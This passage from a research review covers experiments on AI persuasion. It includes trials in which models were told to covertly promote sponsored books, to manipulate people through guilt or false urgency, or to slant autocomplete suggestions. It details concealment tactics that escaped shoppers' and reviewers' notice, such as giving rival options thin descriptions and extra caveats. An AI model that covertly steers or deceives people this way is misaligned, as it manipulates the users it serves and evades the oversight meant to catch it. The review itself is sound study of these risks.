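Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction*. *The AI interviewer* describes an attempt by Cui and colleagues to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which "digital twins", AI models built to answer as particular individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views.

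*The Hidden Puppet Master* tests individual forecasts more directly. Its 1,035 American and British participants each picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. Some chatbots had no hidden aim. Others had a harmful one, such as encouraging people to spend more, or a helpful one, such as pointing them to cheaper options. Some also had a profile of the participant.

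Four models then read the transcripts and tried to predict each person's final rating. They also had each person's starting rating and, in one version of the test, that person's demographic details and personality scores.

| Model | Correlation with real change, no profile | Correlation with profile | Average change predicted, no profile (real: 3.3 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
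| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 6.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 3.2 |

Two of the four models clearly overestimated belief change, although the paper's abstract describes the models as systematically underestimating it. The profiles appreciably helped only DeepSeek, but they were fairly coarse, and a patient's messages about a fear of surgery could be more informative than a personality score.

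Correlations of about 0.4 are better than chance but leave most of the variation unexplained. Real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22. GPT-4o's error was 20.0 and Llama's was 21.9. Llama's predictions partly tracked who would change more, but their errors of scale cancelled almost all of the benefit.

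Even these modest figures may overstate how well a writer can predict a message's effect. The models read finished conversations, including the participant's replies, and a reply like "that's a good point" reveals part of the answer. A writer composing a first letter has no such replies. The starting rating also makes prediction easier, since a person who begins at 95 has little room to rise. The test is therefore better evidence of how well a model can review a finished conversation than of how well it can choose what to write. All four models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, which may do better.

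### Counting manipulative tactics

Instead of predicting a message's effect, a reviewer could look for tactics that seem likely to work, such as appeals to fear. The Google DeepMind experiment with 10,101 participants tested how well the frequency of such tactics correlates with their success. In the public-policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge to count eight tactics, including guilt, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the covert goal and an instruction not to deceive.

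On public policy, both versions of the model changed people's beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the information cards did. More than tripling the rate of these tactics made no significant difference to the results. People were randomly assigned to a version, so this is good evidence that the extra tactics added little on this topic.

In the finance conversations, the instruction to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views, but did not lead significantly more people to switch sides or invest their bonus. In the health conversations, it made people more likely to switch their preference between two food supplements. The version without the instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening the preferences of people who already leaned toward the option it promoted. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so these results don't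 show whether the tactics caused the differences in finance and health.

Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the model chose its tactics during the conversation, and it may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

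*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found that a message's tactics were a poor guide to its effects. GPT-4o scored the conversations using prompts from four earlier systems for assessing manipulation, deception or persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 correlated significantly with the size of people's belief change, at 0.14. Scores for truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulation had correlations close to zero. When the same model forecast the belief change directly, the correlation was 0.46. Reviewers who want to know what a message will do should therefore ask for a forecast of its effect, though appeals to fear and guilt may be good reasons to reject a letter even when they fail to persuade.

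Forecasts that hold in one setting may also fail in another. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another, and warns that results from a controlled setting do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results also differed significantly between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A clinic that learned which sentences raise bookings among British patients might have to repeat the testing in India.

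### Practising on simulated readers

A writer could also test its drafts on simulated readers, which is far cheaper than running a trial with patients. GPT-4 forecast the results of survey experiments in roughly this way, and it ranked their average effects well. Conversations are harder to simulate. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a system that has people report their belief after every message in a discussion with GPT-5. Participants fell into two groups of similar size. One group's beliefs barely changed, while the other's changed a lot early on and then partly reverted.

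Moore and colleagues compared these records with three simulated readers. The first was a language model prompted to play a person with a given starting belief. The second was also given a list of related beliefs and the connections between them. The third stored its beliefs in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities that a fixed rule updates after each argument, and used a language model only to interpret messages and write replies. An LLM judge rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, the network 81, and the two prompted models 65 and 64.

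The prompted models were also oddly susceptible to repetition. Moore and colleagues tried a "naive" persuader that only repeated one sentence, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. It moved both prompted models more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 left the simulated reader's belief almost unchanged at 3%, while repetition raised it from 3% to 92%. Repetition moved the network less than argument did. Moore and colleagues assume the same is true of people, which is plausible, but a human comparison would have made the test stronger.

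On another measure, the simulators were almost equal. Each one started from a real participant's beliefs on a single topic, and the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had started from a similar position. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both prompted models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting one person from another gave an error of 0.151. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. It suggests that a prompted model can roughly predict people's final beliefs while responding to the wrong features of a message.

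That would be a serious problem for a writer that chose its words by their effect on the simulator. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The naive persuader came second when one prompted model was the simulator, first when the other was, and last when the network was. A clinic's system that tested drafts on a simulated patient of the prompted kind could rate a letter that simply repeats "Surgery is right for you" as the best.

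## Trials in which an AI hides its aim from the reader

A writer with a hidden aim can succeed without accurately predicting how each reader will respond if ordinary persuasion works well enough. Several research teams have tested this by giving a language model an aim, letting it choose the words, and measuring how many people it influenced and how many of them noticed.

### The book-shopping experiment

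In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had already described a GPT-4 assistant that steered shoppers towards a product, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured changes in stated beliefs. In the 2026 study, people chose from a large catalogue and expected to receive the book.

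Software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, so people who judged books only on merit would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

| Version | What the system did with sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy |
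| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with the catalogue's own descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Promoted them strongly without saying so | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | Promoted them strongly, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
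| Chat, concealed persuasion | Promoted them while trying not to raise suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A participant's detection accuracy was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

Moving from a search page to a chat window made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the model to persuade. In both unlabelled persuasion versions, they also told it never to reveal that a book was sponsored or that it was trying to influence anyone, so the 61.2% does not show the effect of open persuasion. In the concealed version, the researchers also told it to be subtle.

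The trial tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. All five steered people when told to, and the differences between them were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, in the unlabelled versions the models were also told that participants had consented to deception. The trial therefore shows that these models can steer shoppers covertly, but not that they would do so for an ordinary shop.

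Participants made a real choice, but the stakes were low. After choosing a book, they could swap it for $1, and in every version more than 60% did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People may be easy to steer between books they would give up for a dollar, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery would probably be harder to steer.

### What concealment changed in the text

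Salvi and colleagues used three language models to label every book description for eleven tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. They then compared the sponsored books with the others in the same conversation.

| Difference between sponsored and other books | Persuasion | Concealed persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to the shopper's own tastes, more often for sponsored books | 65 points | 33 points |
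| Caveats and warnings, more often for other books | 55 points | 38 points |
| Thin descriptions, more often for other books | 42 points | 8 points |
| Extra words for sponsored books | 67 words | 29 words |

A thin description reads like a genre label, such as "a collection of horror stories", and gives the shopper no reason to be interested. Under concealment, the gap between sponsored and other books narrowed most in thin descriptions. This was probably because the researchers had told the models to keep all the descriptions similar in length to avoid suspicion, not because the models had worked out what shoppers notice. Sponsored books still got 29 more words on average.

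Outright false praise was rare, so a fact-checker with the catalogue would have caught few plain falsehoods. In the ordinary persuasion version, false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books than for others, but claims about a book's reception that the catalogue could not confirm were 43 points more common.

Caveats about the other books and thin descriptions of them were the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, followed by links to the shopper's tastes. Superlatives and emotional praise had no clear association with choices, but nearly every sponsored description contained them, so there were few descriptions without them for comparison. As in the Google DeepMind experiment, these are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics. Together, though, the measured differences in tactics and style statistically account for over 90%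 of the gap between ordinary and concealed persuasion.

A reviewer who checks only the recommended option could miss much of the persuasion. Suppose a clinic's model writes a letter comparing surgery with physiotherapy, and a nurse reviews it. The letter could describe surgery accurately and warmly, then give physiotherapy one flat sentence and a true warning about how long it takes. The nurse would find nothing wrong with the part about surgery, and to notice the persuasion would have to ask why physiotherapy got so little space.

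### The cost of staying hidden

When the models concealed their persuasion, it was harder to detect but also less effective. Compared with the chat that only placed sponsored books first, ordinary persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points and detection accuracy by 14.3 points. Concealed persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 5.9 points, or about 40% and 41% as much.

Concealment in this trial therefore worked much like using weaker persuasion. If the models had found wording that influenced shoppers without their noticing, detection would have fallen much more than the effect. An operator could still find concealed persuasion worthwhile, because it produced about 14 more sponsored choices per 100 shoppers than placement alone. Only about 4 more shoppers per 100 reported bias, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

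It is uncertain exactly how much influence models lose by concealing their persuasion. Salvi and colleagues tested ordinary persuasion in January 2026 and concealed persuasion in February, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one within a single randomised trial. The instruction about length may also have reduced the models' influence more than a better concealment strategy would have. Sponsored choices fell from 62.5% to 50.6% when Gemini 3 Pro concealed its persuasion, and from 64.2% to 28.7% when DeepSeek did. Each figure comes from only about 80 people, so the difference between the models could be chance. If it is real, some models lose much less influence than others when they conceal their persuasion.

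The people trying to detect bias were the shoppers themselves, not independent reviewers. They were busy choosing a book, saw only their own conversation, and did not know until afterwards that anyone would ask about bias. Most of those who scored zero had noticed nothing. When people did report bias in the concealed version, 68% of the books they named were sponsored, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. An independent reviewer could look for slant from the start and compare many conversations, but would know less about what each shopper wanted. Nobody in the trial rated the conversations for neutrality, so the low detection scores don't show whether the concealed versions would have passed a review.

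### Labels and debriefing

In the labelled version, Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and marked each of those products "Sponsored". Still, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the unlabelled version. The difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 4, so the labels may have helped somewhat.

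Only about 40% of people in this version said they noticed bias. Some may have seen the labels but not thought of a declared promotion as bias. The researchers suggest that shoppers learned from the label which books were sponsored, but that it didn't help them recognise the chatbot's descriptions as persuasion. This seems plausible, especially since some of the slant was in descriptions of unlabelled books. The models also occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

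After the experiment, the researchers explained its purpose, identified the sponsored books, and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, compared with 1 point in the search version. In the ordinary persuasion version, about 152 people had first kept their book, and 26 of them now took the money.

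Salvi and colleagues take the small drop as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced participants, but the test is too weak to establish that. Participants could exchange the book for a dollar but not for a different book, so anyone who now wished they had picked another title could not show it.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI can also influence the person using it to write. When a nurse drafts a letter with an assistant that finishes sentences, the nurse reads its suggestions, and the patient reads the ones the nurse accepts. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test whether such suggestions change users' opinions on a public issue as well as the text.

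Researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue the text whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. At first, the model tended to go along with participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence to return it to its assigned side.

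People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was smaller but still present among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so they had not just accepted its text to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant was favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction.

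Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one view. Only 10% of people who shared that view said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

Outsiders found the slant much easier to see. Jakesch and colleagues asked separate judges which side each suggestion in a sample took, and the judges classified 86% of the complete sentences as supporting the intended side. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judges were answering a direct question about each sentence while the participants were busy writing. But a reviewer could have caught the bias that participants missed by asking which side each suggestion took and counting the answers.

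A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an assistant that favoured the tests. The opinions of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.

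Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, without any suggestions as they typed. The list shifted opinions less than the assistant did, so the arguments alone can't fully explain the assistant's effect. Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of assisted participants who accepted no suggested words. This is surprising because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions, so one would expect those who accepted none to be further from its position than average.

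The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could follow changes in the same people. It covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. About three-quarters of people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

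The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People might change their stated opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Writing on one side of an issue might also make the arguments for that side easier to recall. All three explanations depend on the person's own writing, so they would not apply to a patient who only reads a letter.

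### When a warning helps

Warnings have worked better against a chatbot that argues its case. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, exchanged at least three messages with a model instructed to change that opinion, and answered again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 to discuss housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 to discuss one of 15 political questions.

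Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read a specific warning, which also included the position the model would argue for.

The warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% on average, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. The specific warning did no better than the general one, possibly because the model usually argued against the participant's starting opinion, so its direction would have been obvious after a message or two. Knowing the direction could matter more when a text looks neutral.

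The figure of one half comes from combining percentage reductions across topics. Measured in points on a 100-point scale, the reduction was only about a quarter, since the average change without a warning was 8.4 points and the average reduction was 2.1. Both figures may also be too low, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them. If this accounts for part of the 8.4 points, the warnings removed a larger share of the change that the model caused.

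The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which fell by less than 1 point out of 100. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether warned readers also discount accurate advice.

It isn't clear why this warning worked when the one about writing assistants did not. The wording may have mattered, but accounts of the earlier warning differ. Dolan describes it as an explicit statement that the tool was biased, while Science News compares it to the routine notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, from which people learn nothing about anyone's motives. The task may matter more. Someone debating a chatbot can treat its messages as an opponent's case, but a writing assistant's suggestions get mixed in with the person's own sentences.

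A warning may therefore help most when readers can tell which words to discount. That would also fit the book experiment, where the labels marked the sponsored books but not the lukewarm descriptions of their rivals. The clinic's patient would be worse off than either group, because the survival figure is correct and she has nothing to discount.

### When a change of mind is not manipulation

An AI that explains a complicated tax proposal well ought to change some people's views about it, so a shift in opinion is not by itself evidence of manipulation. Critics need a way to tell good influence from bad that does not depend on which opinions they like.

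*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes *deliberative polls* as the standard for judging an AI's influence on opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again to measure how their opinions have changed. If conversations with an AI move opinions in the same directions, that is some evidence that its influence resembles that of informed discussion.

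The researchers tested this with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed a set of proposals with a model, and the rest chatted with one about travel. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Individual answers changed by about 1 point on a 0-to-10 scale, and the average shifts on the proposals tended to go in the same direction as in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern.

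The resemblance was incomplete, because the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the AI conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out after people talked to a model, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

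The six models changed opinions by similar amounts, even though participants rated the conversations very differently. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than the others on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable its answers were. A reviewer could not have told from these ratings which model changed opinions most.

The benchmark is a limited test for hidden aims. It compares average shifts across many proposals, so it would not reveal a single slanted message. A model would also pass if it secretly promoted a policy that deliberation tends to favour. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results do not imply similar causes, that a poll's organisers have to choose the briefing materials, and that a model could sometimes improve on the poll. They advise against training models to match it.

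The experiments with hidden aims don't need such a benchmark, because what the AI promoted was chosen at random. Informed discussion would not make people prefer books that a computer had marked at random, so it can't explain the rise from 20% to 61%. The two assistants in the 2023 experiment moved similar people in opposite directions on the same question, and careful thought is unlikely to lead people to whichever answer the researchers assigned. These results don't show that anyone was worse off. Most of the books may have been good, and people who kept theirs mostly stood by the decision when they learned how the chatbot had influenced it.

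A real clinic does not choose its aim at random, so it would need something closer to the deliberative standard. It could give a random group of patients both risk figures, information about the alternatives and a long talk with an independent doctor, then record how many choose surgery. If 60% of that group choose it, compared with 70% of patients who get the model's letter, the letter is leading more patients to choose surgery than good information would, even if a nurse would approve every sentence in it.

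## Whether fitting a message to its reader makes it work better

The clinic's model chooses between its two sentences using a file on one patient. *Tailoring* means fitting a message to what the writer knows about a particular reader. Political campaigners who do this with detailed personal data call it *microtargeting*, and AI developers usually call it *personalisation*. Tailoring can work only if some trait of the reader changes how she responds to the wording, the writer knows about that trait, and the text uses it. If the nurse hasn't seen the file, she won't know that this patient is afraid. She may also not know that fear changes how people respond to survival figures, and the sentence "90 in 100 people survive this operation" doesn't mention fear.

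### What a profile can add

A trait can affect how strongly people respond to a message and still be useless for tailoring it. Suppose that half of the clinic's patients are frightened and half are suspicious, and that compared with the death figure, the survival figure raises bookings by 6 percentage points among the frightened patients and 2 points among the suspicious ones. The survival figure works better for both groups, so a clinic that wants bookings can send it to everyone and ignore the files.

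Now suppose that the survival figure lowers bookings by 2 points among suspicious patients. Sending it to everyone raises the average by 2 points, while sending each group the figure that works better on it raises the average by 3. Tailoring adds only 1 point, because it changes the letter only for the half whom the survival figure puts off. In general,

gain from perfect tailoring = share of readers for whom the best single message is the wrong one × what it loses with them

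Mistakes in the files reduce the gain. If the files describe a share q of each group correctly, tailored letters raise bookings by 4q − 1 points. This is more than the 2 points from sending everyone the same letter only if q is above 75%.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research suggesting that a persuasive political message tends to move different kinds of people in broadly similar ways. If so, even a writer that knows its readers well has little to gain from tailoring messages to them.

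### Tested advertisements and messages written on the spot

Campaigners can run tests to find out how different people react to different messages. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested video advertisements about a US immigration bill and universal basic income in a 2023 paper described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. More than 23,000 people either watched one advertisement or received only basic information about the policy. The researchers trained a model on the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on whom, then tested its selections on more than 5,000 other people.

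In a campaign on a single issue, choosing each person's advertisement by one trait, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing, and the advantage varied substantially between the two policies tested. The 70% is relative, so if the best single advertisement moved support by 3 points, the tailored choice would move it by about 5. A clinic could use its past letters and bookings to choose letters for its patients in the same way.

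A model that has only a reader's profile must guess how the traits matter. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for individual participants on four political issues. Some messages used the participant's real traits, some used wrong ones, and some used none. The table gives the percentage-point change in support compared with a control group.

| Issue | Right traits | No traits | Wrong traits |
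| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Messages tailored to their readers' actual traits did no better overall than generic messages, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 nine traits instead of one made no clear difference. Messages tailored to the wrong traits had only half the effect of generic ones.

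Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or have written for a stereotype, as if all Democrats held the same opinions. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with the two critics that testing one model with one way of instructing it cannot show that AI is unable to personalise persuasion.

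*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar penalty for charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person, which consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in another. The paper attributes the penalty to a message seeming less relevant than a generic one when it is plainly meant for somebody else. The clinic's letter may avoid this penalty, because a patient could not tell from the survival figure that the model had mistaken her for someone else.

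### Ratings of advertisements that match a personality

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reached a more favourable conclusion in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), but they measured something different. British participants rated how persuasive ten political advertisements were on a five-point scale and answered a questionnaire about openness to experience, a personality trait. Ratings of real Facebook advertisements fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's. The drop was 0.03 for versions written by ChatGPT and 0.01, not quite statistically significant, for versions written by the older GPT-3.

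Simchon and colleagues calculate that matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000, but their simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale. They justify using ratings by citing the correlation across people, which O'Keefe considers irrelevant to choosing between messages. The experiments show that people find matching advertisements slightly more convincing, but they do not show that these advertisements change more people's minds.

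The same limit applies to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people rated advertisements that matched their personality as more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference.

### Personal data in a conversation

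In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents had the participant's demographic details. When the human and AI opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. Its odds of raising a participant's agreement were 81.2% higher than a human opponent's.

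Those figures combine the effect of the personal data with GPT-4's general skill at debating. In the 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 without the data already had 21.3% higher odds than human opponents, though this could have been chance. People who received the data did no better than people who didn't. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The 2025 article reported that difference as statistically significant, but an *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributes this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the data may have helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

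Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect much more precisely. In three large experiments in Britain, 19 models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. They also trained models on this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person. Personal information added 0.43 points of opinion change on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method of personalizing added more than 1 point, and other changes usually had a larger effect.

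| What the researchers changed | Extra opinion change, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Gave the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Used ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Told the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picked each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, freely downloadable models | 2.32 |
| Did the same with models from OpenAI and xAI | 0.63 |
| Replaced a 200-word message with a conversation | 2.94 to 3.60 |

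The selection model picked replies in much the same way. At each turn, software generated at least 12 drafts, and a second model, trained on earlier changes in belief, chose which one to send. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this selection helped the OpenAI and xAI models less because their drafts varied less.

The most persuasive models also made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, so personal information about the reader added roughly as much as one or two more claims. A reviewer can at least see these claims and check them, which would have been worthwhile here because the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

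*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no clear advantage over a single generic message for either tailored messages or conversations. The result for conversations conflicts with the large gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

### Advice from a model that knows its user

Tailoring can also put people off. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had no memory of earlier sessions, another had summaries of them, and a third had a profile from a long questionnaire. None of the versions was promoting a particular aim.

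Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but most outcomes were the same in all three groups. People felt no closer to a personalised model and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. After the first session, people with a personalised model were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. These standard deviations exclude stable differences between people, so the effects look larger than they would on the usual scale. The gap then narrowed, most clearly for people whose model had a profile.

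On the first day, the model with a memory had only the instruction to personalise, because its memory was still empty, so the way it talked must have put people off. The clinic's letter would not provoke this reaction, because it doesn't show that the model has used the file.

A model may also have information that its user never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. The model argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, it received the measurements and was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned of this only halfway through. They moved towards the model's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those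 without.

It is unclear whether reading the person correctly made the difference. The model without the measurements also lacked the instructions to adapt its tone, so the measurements were not the only difference between the two versions. In a preliminary test, researchers saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every reply written with both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15% of replies written with the instructions alone. The measurements therefore changed the text, but another person's heartbeat might have had the same effect. The test also suggests that a reviewer who looks for emotional adaptation can notice it, but cannot tell whether it suits the person.

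### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare a tailored message with. In the invented example where the survival figure puts suspicious patients off, correct tailoring beats the best single letter by 1 point. It beats letters sent to the wrong groups, which lower bookings by 1 point on average, by 4 points. Comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can make tailoring look much more powerful than comparing them with a good generic message. Comparing a model with human persuaders also includes the model's advantages other than tailoring.

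The kind of information a writer has about the reader also matters. Age and party only hint at what someone thinks, while her own reasons give the writer something to answer. But in a conversation, even a model without a profile can respond to what the person says. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a profile adds to such conversations, in which people had often explained themselves by the second or third message. A letter gets no replies, so a profile could in principle matter more there, although GPT-4's single messages on four political issues showed no such benefit.

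Tailoring also covers different kinds of changes to a text. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) distinguishes matching tone, length and hedging to a reader's personality from matching the framing and emphasis of arguments to the reader's values. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), an AI appeals to duty when advising cooperative people and to personal gain when advising individualists. The assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses analogies from the user's own background, which might make an argument easier to follow without making it more appealing. That paper also cites evidence that personalisation works on people with weak or moderate opinions but not on those with strong personal feelings. A patient who dreads surgery may therefore be harder to persuade with a tailored message than the average participant in these experiments.

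### Persuading people without working out what they think

A writer without a file on the reader would have to find out what the reader believes and wants. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could do this. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires. *Planning* theory of mind is using that understanding to work out how to change what someone does.

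In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target doesn't know four of them. A rational target will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and does not learn two others. Which facts these are depends on what the target already knows and values. The persuader could see this information in some games and had to ask for it in others.

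Revealing everything therefore loses the game. A persuader who reveals facts at random n times, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then hitting both helpful ones. The probability is highest at n = 6, where it is about 7.5%.

Moore and colleagues first used a program as the target. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. They then used people playing an assigned role, and finally people with their own views.

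| Target | o3, views visible | Human, views visible | o3, views hidden | Human, views hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| Person in an assigned role | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| Person with their own views | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

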